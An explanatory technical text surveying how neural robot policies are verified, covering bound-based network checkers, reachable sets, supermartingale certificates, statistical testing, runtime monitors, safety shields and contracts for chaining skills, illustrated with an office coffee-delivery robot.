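A real robot's position and speed can take any value in a range, so a model checker cannot list its states. Two other approaches handle real-valued states without rounding them to a grid. One bounds what the network and the robot can do from a whole region of states. The other searches for a certificate, a function over states whose behaviour in single steps proves a bound for whole runs.

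### Checking one decision

The most mature tools check a single decision by determining whether any input in a given region makes the network choose a forbidden action. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot that has a laser range sensor and can go forward, left or right. When an obstacle is directly ahead, the region contains every sensor reading that noise could produce, and the network fails the check if "forward" gets the highest score for any of them.

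Exact solvers turn the network and the forbidden result into one set of constraints and search for an input that meets them all. Any such input is a counterexample, which is useful for debugging. The problem is NP-hard, and in the worst case the search time grows exponentially with the network's size.

Other tools compute bounds instead. Suppose a sensor reading x lies between 0 and 1, and the score for turning minus the score for going forward is h₁ − h₂ + 0.3, where h₁ and h₂ are two units of the network that both happen to equal x. The difference is always 0.3, so the robot always turns. But a tool that tracks only the range of each unit can only show that the difference lies between −0.7 and 1.3, which doesn't rule out going forward. If the tool splits the region into quarters, h₁ and h₂ can differ by at most 0.25 in each quarter, so the score difference is at least 0.05 and the robot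 is proved to always turn. Splitting takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs, since cutting each of ten inputs into quarters gives 4¹⁰ pieces, about a million. More advanced tools need fewer splits because they use linear bounds that track how each unit depends on the input.

Marzari and colleagues compared such tools on policies for aircraft collision avoidance, aircraft formation flying, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a simulated spacecraft. Many tools performed similarly on the collision-avoidance benchmark. On the other policies, tools that compute bounds consistently beat exact solvers as the number of checks grew. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl, scaled well across the benchmarks.

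Finding all the inputs that lead to a forbidden action is harder. The table gives the running time of four methods and, in brackets, the share of these inputs that each found.

| Policy | Exact method | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (VCAS) | 6,352 s (100%) | 12.8 s (90.8%) | 0.65 s (90.5%) | 0.3 s (90.5%) |
| Pole balancing | – | 32 s (75.5%) | 2 s (76.5%) | 4.5 s (76.8%) |
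| Spacecraft landing | – | 85 s (75.1%) | 12 s (76.5%) | 59 s (75.6%) |
| Formation flying | – | 656 s (78.7%) | 260 s (85.0%) | 66 s (90.1%) |

The last two methods save time by sampling, with errors of up to 0.5%. Marzari and co-workers developed both, and the figures come from their own earlier experiments. Knowing three quarters of the bad inputs can help an engineer decide what to retrain, but it does not show that the policy is safe everywhere else.

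### From one decision to a whole run

Suppose a tool has proved that a robot always brakes when a wall is less than one metre ahead. The robot reaches that distance at 2 metres per second, and braking slows it by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs two metres to stop. It hits the wall even though the proof is correct, because the proof covers which action the network chooses but not how that action changes the robot's position and speed.

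The most direct way to cover whole runs is to compute reachable sets. A tool starts with a set of possible states, bounds the actions the network can choose there, and uses a model of the robot's motion to bound the next states. It then repeats this from the new set. Each set must contain every state the robot could be in, so it usually also contains some states the robot can't reach. The next step starts from those states too, so the error can grow.

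For example, let x be a robot's position in metres relative to the centre line of a corridor, negative on the left, and suppose the policy halves the robot's distance from the line at every step by moving it −0.5x. A robot that starts within 1 metre of the line is within 1 millimetre of it after ten steps. A tool that tracks only ranges computes a much looser bound. Since x is between −1 and 1, the move is between −0.5 and 0.5, so the tool puts the next position between −1.5 and 1.5. It doesn't track that the robot moves left when it is on the right. After ten steps, its bound is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 metres.

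Marzari and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Everett and colleagues that uses linear approximations to limit this problem. Its bounds still loosen over longer runs, and tightening them requires splitting the sets, as when checking a single decision.

Only three entries in the survey's comparison of tools and papers cover more than one step. Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for these multi-step checks, so they do not compare running times. They attribute the lack of benchmarks to the difficulty of modelling motion, uncertainty and temporal requirements.

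Reachable sets also don't show how likely each state is. If noise can push the robot slightly towards a wall at every step, the reachable set may eventually include the wall, even if the chance of enough pushes in a row is one in a billion. A certificate can account for these probabilities.

### How a certificate bounds the risk

Suppose the policy is fixed and we have a function V that assigns a number to each state, with these properties:

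- V is never negative.
- From any safe state, the expected value of V after one step is no higher than its current value.
- V is at least 1 at every unsafe state.
- V is 0.05 at the starting state.

Then the probability that the robot ever becomes unsafe is at most 5%. Suppose we stop each run after N steps, or earlier if the robot becomes unsafe. V does not rise in expectation at any step, so its expected value at the end is at most 0.05. Let p be the probability that the robot becomes unsafe within N steps. V ends at 1 or more in those runs and at 0 or more in the others, so its expected value is at least p. Therefore p ≤ 0.05. The bound is the same for every N, so it also holds for runs that never end.

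A supermartingale is a random quantity that never rises in expectation, and V is a supermartingale certificate. For example, a gambler who starts with 5 cents, plays only fair or unfavourable games and cannot go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever having a dollar.

One formula can cover infinitely many states. Suppose a robot is x metres from the edge of the gallery, where x can be any real number, and the hall has no far wall. At each step, the robot moves 10 centimetres away from the edge with probability 0.6 and 10 centimetres towards it with probability 0.4. Let V(x) = (2/3)^(10x). A step away multiplies V by 2/3 and a step towards the edge multiplies it by 3/2. The expected value after one step is therefore

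(0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 3/2) · V(x) = V(x).

V is at least 1 when the robot has reached the gallery (x ≤ 0). At x = 0.75, V is about 0.048, so a robot that starts 75 centimetres away has less than a 5% chance of ever entering.

Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates*, combine this rule with a converse from a textbook, which is that a suitable V always exists if the true risk is at most 5%. It exists because the probability of ever becoming unsafe from each state is itself such a function. V can still be hard to find, since computing this probability was the original problem.

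### Adding the automaton

V can handle sequences of events if it depends on the DFA state as well as the environment state. The unsafe states are then the pairs in which the DFA state is "failed". Proving a delivery also requires evidence of progress, because a robot can avoid breaking anything by never moving.

A second function U can provide this evidence if it is never negative and falls by at least 1 in expectation at every step until the run ends. The expected number of steps is then at most U's starting value, so the run ends with probability 1. The table gives both functions for the previous section's finite model of the office robot, without a time limit.

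| Pair | Risk V | Progress U |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, no coffee | 0.081 | 7.1 |
| Office, no coffee | 0.081 | 8.1 |
| Kitchen, has coffee | 0.05 | 5 |
| Hall, has coffee | 0.05 | 4 |
| Office, done | 0 | 0 |
| Gallery, failed | 1 | 0 |

For example, from the hall with coffee, the expected next value of V is 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.38 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.05, and that of U is 0.60 × 5 = 3, one less than before. A robot that starts without coffee therefore fails with probability at most 0.081, and with probability 1 it eventually either delivers the coffee or fails. It delivers the coffee with probability at least 0.919, which matches the model checker's result. If the robot's position were real-valued, V and U would each have one formula in the position for each DFA state.

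Requirements on endless runs need a different kind of automaton. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) gave the first certificate for all ω-regular requirements. It uses Streett automata, which are deterministic and so avoid the difficulty with choices in Büchi automata. A Streett automaton has one or more pairs (A, B) of sets of states. It accepts a trace if, for each pair, the run visits A only finitely often or visits B infinitely often. To require a robot to keep returning to its charging point, let A be all states and B the charging point. To require it to eventually stay there forever, let A be all states except the charging point and B the empty set.

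The certificate for a pair is a non-negative function of the state. In expectation, it must fall by at least a fixed amount ε at states in A but not in B, may rise by up to a fixed amount M at states in B, and may not rise elsewhere. If a run kept visiting A forever after it stopped visiting B, the function would keep falling in expectation, which is impossible because it can't go below zero. Each pair needs its own function. These conditions need to hold only within an invariant, a set that contains the starting state and that the run never leaves.

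One example is a process that starts at 0 and, with equal probability, either counts up through the positive integers or runs through the odd negative ones. The requirement is that the number is even infinitely often or eventually stays negative. Neither condition alone holds with probability 1, and earlier certificates could not prove the combined requirement. A function that is 1 on odd numbers and 0 on even ones proves it. The function's value falls at positive odd numbers, may rise at even ones, and stays at 1 at negative numbers.

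Abate, Giacobbe and Roy also automated the search. An engineer chooses a template, such as a polynomial with unknown coefficients, and a solver looks for a certificate, an invariant and a policy together. Their certificates apply only to requirements that hold with probability 1.

Two papers from 2025 removed this restriction. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, by Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, combines two functions. One shows that the system stays within a certain region with at least the required probability. The other shows that, with probability 1, the system either leaves that region or visits accepting states infinitely often. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, by Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, uses a similar combination.

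Henzinger and colleagues illustrate theirs with a point that starts between 2 and 3 on a line and moves at each step by a random amount between −2 and 1. If it ever passes 100, it stops permanently. The requirement is to keep visiting the negative side or zero. The point drifts left by 0.5 per step on average, so it almost always complies, but the probability is not exactly 1. Their safety rule also uses the limits on the size of each step, which here span a range of 3. Applied to the function x − 100, it bounds the probability of passing 100 by

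exp(−8 × 97 × 0.5 / 3²) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

The automated search requires polynomial descriptions of the system and its controller, which rules out most neural policies. It was tested on random walks.

### Which correct systems have certificates

A valid certificate proves the requirement, but a correct system may not have one. Kura and Unno (2025), in *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification*, found a very simple program that is correct but has no certificate of this kind. The equivalent for the patrol robot is a first round that takes one step, a second that takes two, and so on. The robot keeps returning to its charging point forever. But the certificate function must fall by at least nε during round n, and it can rise by at most M at each visit to the charging point. After n rounds, it has risen by at most nM and fallen by at least εn(n + 1)/2, so it must eventually become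 negative, which a valid certificate does not allow.

Kura and Unno solve this by removing the limit on how much the function can rise in B. Such a certificate exists whenever the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B is finite. Some correct systems still have no such certificate. A robot that moves one place left or right with equal probability on an endless line returns to its starting point with probability 1, but the expected time until it returns is infinite. A function that falls by at least ε per step would imply a finite expected time, so no such function exists for this robot.

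They also devised a certificate that exists for every system that meets its requirement with probability 1. The certificate's values are probability distributions instead of numbers, which makes it hard to find automatically. Their prototype tool therefore searches for a weaker certificate, which still works for some systems that the 2024 version cannot handle.

Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues then achieved completeness with ordinary numbers. Their example is a casino that gives a gambler $1 and offers fair one-dollar bets. A gambler who goes into debt can keep playing with borrowed money, but at worse odds. With probability 1, the gambler eventually goes into debt and stays there. But the expected time until the first debt is infinite, so none of the earlier certificates that use ordinary numbers apply.

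The new proof treats debt as an absorbing region, here meaning a set from which the chance of returning to the unwanted set A is below some fixed number less than 1. If the chance of winning a bet while in debt is 45%, a gambler who owes $1 gets out of debt with probability 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. Each fall into debt therefore has at least an 18% chance of being permanent, so the probability of escaping infinitely many times is 0. The proof uses one function to bound the chance of getting out of debt and others to show that a solvent gambler eventually falls into it.

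This method gives a certificate for every ω-regular requirement that holds with probability 1. If the probability is lower, certificates can prove a bound as close to the true value as desired. Both results apply to systems whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. For real-valued states, a valid certificate is still a proof, but it is an open problem whether every correct system has such a certificate. The obstacle is the lack of a complete rule for proving that a system with real-valued states reaches a given region with probability 1. Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues also leave open how to find their certificates automatically.

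### Value functions as certificates

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms already learn a value function v(s), which is the expected discounted reward from state s under the current policy. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with suitable rewards, if a policy meets its requirement with probability 1, its value function contains a certificate.

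The simplest case is a requirement to keep returning to a target, such as the charging point. The agent earns 1 for each step at the target and 0 elsewhere. Away from the target there is no immediate reward, so v(s) = γ · E[v(next state)]. The expected next value is therefore v(s)/γ, which is larger than v(s). The value rises as the robot approaches the target, so the function

W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − v(s)

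falls. W is never negative, because no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ), and it may rise at the target. These are the conditions for a certificate without the limit M.

For example, suppose a robot returns to its charging point every ten steps and γ = 0.9. The value is 1.54 at the charging point and 0.59 one step later, with nine steps to go. W therefore rises from 8.46 to 9.41 as the robot leaves, then falls at every step until it returns.

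The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- There is an invariant that contains the start.
- From every state in the invariant, the robot reaches the target with probability 1.
- A single number H bounds the expected time to reach it from every state in the invariant outside the target.

The last assumption ensures that W falls by at least (1 − γ)γᴴ⁻¹ at each step, and not by ever smaller amounts.

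For a general Streett pair, the agent must also earn 1 in states from which it will never visit A or B again. These states depend on the policy, and Abate, Contro and colleagues call computing them "generally unrealistic". In their alternative, the agent gets a reward in B and a penalty in A outside B, and discounts only at those steps. This version assumes a single bound H on the average number of times the agent visits A before it next reaches B. They present it as requiring knowledge only of the specification, but the minimum ratio of reward to penalty depends on H, so an engineer must also know something about the policy's behaviour to choose suitable rewards. With H = 7 and γ = 0.99, the reward must be at least 8.4 times the penalty.

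Neither version applies to the office robot with a 0.919 chance of delivery, because the theorems require success with probability 1.

Abate, Contro and colleagues tested both versions in a 20-by-20 maze where the robot slips sideways in a third of its attempted moves. For each of eight requirements, they took one policy that met it with probability 1 and one that did not. They calculated the value functions exactly and checked the certificate conditions at every state in the invariant. Only the satisfying policies passed, and all of them did. This matched the results of a model checker, which computed satisfaction probabilities from 0.02 to 0.83 for the failing policies. The results confirm the theorems, but the maze is finite, so a model checker could settle these cases without certificates. The experiment did not test the continuous problems that motivate the theorems.

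### From exact values to a trained network

In a continuous environment, the value function would be a neural network trained on samples, and its estimates would contain errors. Even small errors can invalidate the certificate when the policy is perfect. With γ = 0.99, the value must rise by only about 1% per step away from the target, so if the network overestimates it by 1% at one state and underestimates it by 1% at the next, the estimate falls instead.

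These errors cannot produce a false proof if the engineer checks the certificate conditions directly. A function that meets them at every state in the invariant is a valid certificate, however it was found and even if nobody has verified the theorem's assumptions. But the engineer must find the invariant separately, and the check must cover infinitely many states, so testing a sample of them is not enough. The check must also bound the value network's expected output after one step, which depends on the policy network, the robot's motion and the noise.

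The tools for this check have the same limits as those for single decisions. Exact solvers do not scale to large networks, and splitting the state space does not scale to many dimensions, as Badings, Koops and colleagues explain in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024). Marzari and colleagues note that learned certificates in general replace the problem of verifying a policy with that of verifying the certificate.

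Researchers have trained neural certificates for narrower requirements, particularly reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) describes a method that trains the certificate and the controller together for such tasks in continuous time, so the certificate's conditions can guide changes to the controller. Abate, Contro and colleagues report that no method yet learns certificates from data for ω-regular requirements in general. They also leave open how to diagnose and correct a value network that fails the check. If it isn't already known whether the policy is correct, a failed check could mean that the value estimates are inaccurate, the invariant is wrong or the policy violates the requirement.

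## Judging a skill from its runs

Model checkers and certificates need a description of how the environment behaves. An engineer may not have one, or may receive the skill from a supplier as a sealed program. The engineer can still run the skill, record its traces and check each one against the specification.

### Bounding the failure rate

Statistical model checking estimates the satisfaction probability from a sample of runs. The engineer runs the skill N times, feeds each trace to the DFA and counts the rejections. Let p be the true probability that the DFA rejects a run. If the runs are independent, all N succeed with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. When every run has succeeded, the engineer rules out each p for which this result would have had a probability below some small δ. The remaining values satisfy

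p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/N).

With δ = 0.05 and 300 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.99%, so the satisfaction probability is at least 99% with 95% confidence. The confidence level describes how reliable the test is. A robot that fails in exactly 1% of its runs still has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 without a failure.

| Upper bound on the failure rate | Runs needed without a failure, at 95% confidence |
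|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 |

At one minute per run, the last row would take 5.7 years.

If some runs fail, the engineer can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the largest failure rate p that gives k or fewer failures in N runs a probability of at least δ. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to test policies treated as black boxes. To show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%, its test needs 45 runs if none fails, 77 if one fails and 2,275 if 100 fail. The paper avoids the common textbook interval based on the normal distribution, which is unreliable near 0 and would put the failure rate at exactly 0 after 300 runs with no failures.

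GS and colleagues also suggest collecting runs gradually, and continuing only while the skill can still pass. This weakens the guarantee unless the engineer corrects for checking the results more than once. If a skill fails in exactly 5% of runs, it has a 9.9% chance of passing after 45 runs, but a 14.5% chance of passing after either 45 or 77 runs.

### When the conditions change

The bound assumes that the runs are independent and take place under the conditions in which people will use the skill. Suppose an engineer does 30 runs on each of ten days, and whether the robot fails depends only on that day's light. The 300 runs then contain only ten independent observations, and if every run succeeds, the upper bound on the failure rate is 26%, not 1%.

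GS and colleagues measured the effect of changed conditions in simulation. They trained 12 policies, one for each combination of three robots and four learning algorithms, and ran each 10,000 times per setting. A run failed if the robot did not complete its task or exceeded a safety budget. Without added noise, only two policies had an upper bound on their failure rate within the 5% limit. A third failed in 4.6% of its runs, but its upper bound was 5.1%.

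One of the two successful policies controls a four-legged robot with a speed limit. The table shows its failure rates when the researchers added random noise, scaled to the range of each sensor or motor command.

| Added noise | Task not completed | Safety budget exceeded | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| 5% in the motor commands | 3.3% | 0.1% | 3.4% |
| 10% in the motor commands | 16.2% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
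| 5% in the sensors | 91.2% | 0.0% | 91.2% |

The first row is valid for runs without noise, but it gives no bound for a robot with slightly worse sensors. Testing only safety would also have missed the problem, because a robot that barely moves does not break a speed limit.

The bound on a policy's failure rate also depends on the safety budget. Training targeted an average safety cost of 25 per run, while the test allowed 100. Across nine settings with small adversarial disturbances, the average upper bound on this policy's failure rate was 3.2% with a budget of 100, but 80% with a budget of 25. The bound can be this high at the training target because many individual runs can exceed a limit on the average.

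Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, made statistical checking part of training. They trained neural controllers to balance a pole on a cart and to fly a four-rotor drone. A controller passed the test if they could conclude with 99% confidence that it broke a safety limit or fell short of a minimum reward in at most 1% of runs of a fixed length. If it failed, they added the failed runs to its training scenarios, trained it further and restarted the test. Once it passed, they enlarged the region of starting states and repeated the process.

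Their controllers passed on regions 6 times as large as the original ones for the cart and 224 times as large for the drone. Four versions of a standard deep reinforcement-learning method all failed, although their training had converged to similar rewards. On the original regions, they broke safety limits in 2.6–13.7% of cart runs and 5.3–47.6% of drone runs. On the enlarged regions, those rates rose to 7.1–20.2% for the cart and 15.0–54.1% for the drone.

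This kind of bound applies to the average over starting states, so a controller could fail every time from a patch that makes up 0.5% of the region and still meet the 1% limit. The bound also applies only to the simulator. One of the cart controllers passed the test on the original region but could not balance the real pole. Another controller from the same stage, trained with noise in its sensors and motor commands, could balance it.

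Random runs are also slow to find rare failures. Falsification instead searches for starting states and disturbances that make the skill fail. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) describe falsification as effective for finding bugs but note that it offers no guarantee when it finds none. Its results also can't be used to estimate the failure rate, because the search favours the worst cases.

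### Verdicts during a run

A monitor reads events as they happen and reports a verdict on the trace so far. The verdict is "met" if every continuation of the trace satisfies the specification, "broken" if no continuation does, and "undecided" otherwise. A finite trace is called a good prefix in the first case and a bad prefix in the second.

For a specification on finite traces, software can compute the verdict for each DFA state in advance. It finds all the states reachable from that state, including the state itself. If all of them are accepting, the verdict is "met", and if none is, the verdict is "broken". *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) points out that these two verdicts are permanent, because a good or bad prefix remains so however the trace continues.

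In the office robot's DFA, the state "failed" gives the verdict "broken". The other three states give "undecided" while the run continues, since a breakage is still possible. The skill stops on delivery, so the verdict then becomes "met". If six moves pass without a delivery, the verdict becomes "broken".

| Move | Clean delivery | Delivery with breakage | Office too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∅, undecided | {d}, broken | {o}, undecided |
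| 2 | {c}, undecided | {c}, broken | ∅, undecided |
| 3 | ∅, undecided | ∅, broken | ∅, undecided |
| 4 | ∅, undecided | ∅, broken | {c}, undecided |
| 5 | {o}, met | {o}, broken | ∅, undecided |
| 6 | – | – | ∅, broken |

In the last column, the robot could no longer deliver in time after its first move, since it needed six more moves and had five left. The monitor doesn't detect this because it allows for every sequence of events, including ones that are impossible in this building, such as collecting coffee on the next move. A monitor with a map of the building could have reported the failure five moves earlier.

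"Undecided" can describe both a robot that is still working after a clean delivery, which has satisfied the requirement so far, and one still on its way to the kitchen, which has not. The monitors in *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) distinguish these cases by also reporting whether the trace would be acceptable if it ended now.

### Requirements that no monitor can settle

No finite run can settle whether a patrol robot returns to its charger infinitely often, so the verdict on this requirement is always "undecided".

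*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) shows that the same is true of "every request is eventually answered", or G(r → F a), where r is a request and a is an answer. Any finite trace can be extended to satisfy the formula, with an answer at every later step, or to violate it, with a request at every later step and no answer. So no finite trace is a good or bad prefix, and a monitor for this formula is useless. Statistical checking doesn't help, because it needs a yes or no for each run.

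Later events can settle some undecided verdicts. Suppose the robot must break nothing until it reaches the office (¬d U o). While it wanders in the hall, the verdict is "undecided", but reaching the office or breaking a decoration would settle it. An "ugly prefix" is a finite trace that no further events can turn into a good or bad prefix. Every ugly prefix gives the verdict "undecided", but *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) stresses that not every undecided prefix is ugly.

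Amjad and colleagues compare several definitions of a monitorable requirement. A weak definition requires only that at least one good or bad prefix exist. A stricter one, from Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, rules out ugly prefixes, so a verdict always remains possible. For example, the requirement "be in the office at the second step, or return to the charger infinitely often" is weakly monitorable, because being in the office at the second step satisfies it. If the robot is elsewhere at that step, no verdict is possible afterwards, so the requirement fails the stricter definition.

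Under the weak definition, combining two monitorable requirements can produce one that isn't monitorable. For example, "be inside the office at the second step, or return to the charger infinitely often" and "be outside the office at the second step, or return to the charger infinitely often" are both weakly monitorable. A robot can't be both inside and outside the office at that step, so satisfying both requirements means returning to the charger infinitely often, which no monitor can ever confirm or rule out. Under the stricter definition, combining monitorable requirements with "and", "or" and "not" always gives another monitorable one.

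In practice, the remedy is usually to add a deadline. "Answer every request within 30 steps" has bad prefixes, so a monitor can detect a violation, although it can never confirm the requirement while the robot keeps running. Another option is to give a more detailed verdict. For a requirement of the form "always s", the monitors in *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2018) also track three weaker versions: s holds from some point on, infinitely often, or at least once. After one step with s and one without, "always" is violated and "at least once" is satisfied, but the other two are undecided.

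### Replacing an action before it does harm

A monitor reports a broken decoration only after the robot has broken it. A shield, like the filter in the Atari experiments, replaces a risky action before the robot carries it out, but it also accounts for what the action could lead to later. For this it normally needs a model, which must contain every transition that can occur and, if the specification allows some risk, the probability of each.

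Heck, Macák and colleagues explain in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) that a classical shield blocks every action that could eventually lead to a bad state, however small the probability. In the coarse model of the office, one trip in twenty to the office ends in the gallery, while trips to the kitchen are safe. A classical shield against breakage would therefore block every trip to the office, which would also stop the robot from delivering any coffee.

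Allowing a limited risk creates a different problem, because no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every acceptable policy alone. Heck and colleagues prove this with an example of the following form. Suppose a robot starts in the left or right corridor with equal probability, each corridor has a shortcut that is certain to break something, and the specification allows breakage in at most half of all runs. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one corridor is acceptable, but a policy that takes it in both is not. When the policy chooses the shortcut on the left, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the right. A shield that allows both shortcuts therefore permits an unacceptable policy, while one that blocks either shortcut interferes with an acceptable policy.

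A shield can still guarantee the limit by using one of the shortcuts. Heck and colleagues build shields that start restrictive and gradually allow more, based on recorded histories of a policy's choices. These shields keep their guarantee and, in the experiments, block less than other safe shields, but they can need many histories.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) connects shields directly to regular languages by using a DFA that accepts exactly the bad prefixes of a safety requirement. The agent learns in the product of the environment and this DFA, with one policy trained for the task and a backup policy trained only for safety. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield checks the risk of taking that action and then following the backup policy for the rest of the run. If the risk is above a threshold, the backup policy chooses the action instead.

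The method has three versions, which differ in what they know about the environment:

- The first knows the transition probabilities and can shield the agent from the start of training.
- The second estimates them from experience. Its guarantee requires the agent to try every action in every state a number of times that grows with |S|(H/ε)², where |S| is the number of states, H is the number of steps within which danger must show itself and ε is the accuracy needed. With 100 states, H = 10 and ε = 0.01, this expression is already 100 million.
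- The third learns the risk directly, without a model, and its guarantee holds only in the limit of endless training.

Goodall and Belardinelli compared the first version with ProbShield, an earlier method that is also given the probabilities but divides the permitted risk among the possible next states. The table gives the average reward per run and, in brackets, the measured probability of staying safe.

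| Task | Required probability | RECREG | ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 (0.951) | −26.0 (0.990) |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.00 (1.000) | 0.93 (0.978) |
| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 26.3 (0.997) | 19.0 (0.985) |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.995 (0.997) | 0.966 (0.993) |

Each method fell slightly short of the required probability in one task, though within the margin of error. Both methods had the same information and the same limit, so the loss of reward under ProbShield comes from the shield's design. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this loss to the large set of choices the agent must learn to handle.

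The requirement itself can also reduce the reward. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026), the constrained agent had to keep leaving the most rewarding area to visit other places, so it earned less than an unconstrained one. It satisfied its specification 99.56% of the time during training, and 95.2% in a harder task with moving targets.

When the requirement fits the task, a shield can instead help the agent learn. *Seaquest* is a video game in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface for oxygen. In *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), even agents with a suboptimal shield learned this game faster and played it better than agents without one.

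Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small, discrete environments. Goodall and Belardinelli also tried theirs on *Seaquest*, where the agent learns its own model of the game, so the safety guarantee depends on that model's accuracy. One requirement was to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, which takes a DFA with 31 states. The shielded agent earned more reward than agents trained with other safety methods and had a low violation rate.

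### Finding the part that failed

A verdict of "broken" does not show which part of a long specification the robot violated. The DFA's state gives some indication, but it omits anything irrelevant to the rest of the run. For example, the office robot's DFA is in the same state whether the robot visited the office early or waited in the hall.

*Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026) presents an algorithm that keeps a separate record for every part of an LTLf formula. It arranges the formula as a tree, with single events at the bottom and the whole requirement at the top. After each step of the run, it works up the tree and labels every part as true, false or open at each time step so far. When the run ends, it changes the remaining open labels to true or false.

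The table applies this to the run in which the office robot visits the office too early. The formula is F(c ∧ X F o) ∧ G ¬d.

| Part of the formula | Label after move 4 | Label after the run |
|---|---|---|
| o at move 1 | true | true |
| c at move 4 | true | true |
| X F o at move 4 (office visit after the coffee) | open | false |
| F(c ∧ X F o) at move 1 (delivery) | open | false |
| G ¬d at move 1 (no breakage) | open | true |
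| Whole formula at move 1 | open | false |

Only the office visit after the coffee is missing. If an engineer tracked a thousand runs this way and found the same pattern in most failures, the return trip would be the first thing to examine.

The extra detail takes more computation. For a trace of n steps and a tree of height L, the number of operations is at most proportional to 2ᴸn², whereas a DFA makes one transition per step. The label "open" is also less informative than a monitor's "undecided". The algorithm combines the parts' labels without checking whether the parts contradict each other, so it can label "F c and not F c" as open, although no trace can satisfy it.

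Brindise and colleagues prove that every "true" or "false" label is correct, but they leave experiments with learning agents to future work, so it is not yet known how much the method helps repair a skill. A "false" label identifies the requirement that the recorded trace violated, but not the cause. The cause could be a bad choice by the policy or an event that a detector missed.

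## Combining checked skills into longer tasks

A long task usually requires several skills in sequence. An engineer who has checked each skill would like to conclude that the whole sequence works without testing every new combination. Whether that conclusion is justified depends largely on the hand-over, when one skill stops and the next starts.

### Two hand-overs that fail

Suppose the office robot now has two skills, one that collects coffee in the kitchen and one that brings it to the office. Under a new rule, the robot must never block a doorway for more than three steps in a row. Let b be the event "blocking a doorway". The coffee skill can produce the trace ∅, {c}, {b}, {b}, and the delivery skill can produce {b}, {b}, ∅, {o}. Each trace obeys the rule, but if the second directly follows the first, the robot blocks a doorway for four steps in a row.

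The engineer can find this fault from the specifications alone. If the coffee skill's traces all belong to a regular language L₁ and the delivery skill's to L₂, then the traces of the sequence belong to L₁ ; L₂, which is also regular. The engineer can compare the DFA for this language with the DFA for the doorway rule to find any trace that violates the rule. Some rules, such as "never break a decoration", always hold for the sequence if they hold for both skills. But the sequence may break a rule that counts something or limits its duration, such as "make at most one delivery", even if each skill obeys it.

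One fix is to keep the rule's DFA running when the delivery skill takes over, and to include the DFA's state in that skill's starting conditions. The delivery skill can block the doorway for two more steps, so it may start only if the robot has blocked the doorway for at most one step so far.

The other kind of failure does not show up in the specifications. Suppose the engineer checked the delivery skill only with the robot facing the passage, but the coffee skill sometimes leaves it facing the gallery. The delivery skill begins by driving forward, so the robot enters the gallery and breaks the decoration. This happens even though both skills passed their checks and no trace in L₁ ; L₂ contains a breakage. The check on the delivery skill never covered this starting state, and no event records which way the robot is facing.

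### Entry and exit conditions as contracts

Neary and colleagues rule out this second failure by giving each skill a kind of contract, which it fulfils if, from every entry state, it reaches an exit state within a time limit with probability at least p. Two skills fit together only if either all or none of the first skill's exit states are entry states of the second. The coffee and delivery skills above don't fit, because facing the passage is an entry state of the delivery skill but facing the gallery is not.

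When all the skills fit together, a small MDP can describe the whole task. Each state in this MDP is a group of environment states from which the same skills may start, and each action is a skill. A skill that succeeds with probability p leads to the group containing its exit states with that probability, and otherwise to a failure state. A planner chooses which skill to run in each group, and standard methods compute the probability of reaching the goal.

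The main theorem is that if every skill fulfils its contract, the true probability of completing the task is at least the probability in this high-level model. The proof adds one skill at a time. Suppose the robot completes the first skill with probability at least p₁. It is then in one of that skill's exit states, all of which are entry states of the second skill. The second skill succeeds with probability at least p₂ from any of these states, so the robot completes both skills with probability at least p₁p₂. The same argument works for the third skill.

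The proof does not assume that the skills fail independently. The second skill's contract holds in every hand-over state, even if success in the first skill makes some of those states much more likely than others.

For three skills with success probabilities of at least 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, the bound is

0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.941,

which misses a target of 0.95 although every skill exceeds 0.95 on its own. Raising the first skill to 0.98 would be enough. If all three were equally reliable, each would need 0.95^(1/3) ≈ 0.983. Ten equal skills would each need 0.995, and a hundred would each need 0.9995.

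With a bound of 0.941, the engineer knows only that these three contracts are too weak to prove the target of 0.95. The sequence may still meet that target if the skills do better than their contracts require from the states that actually occur.

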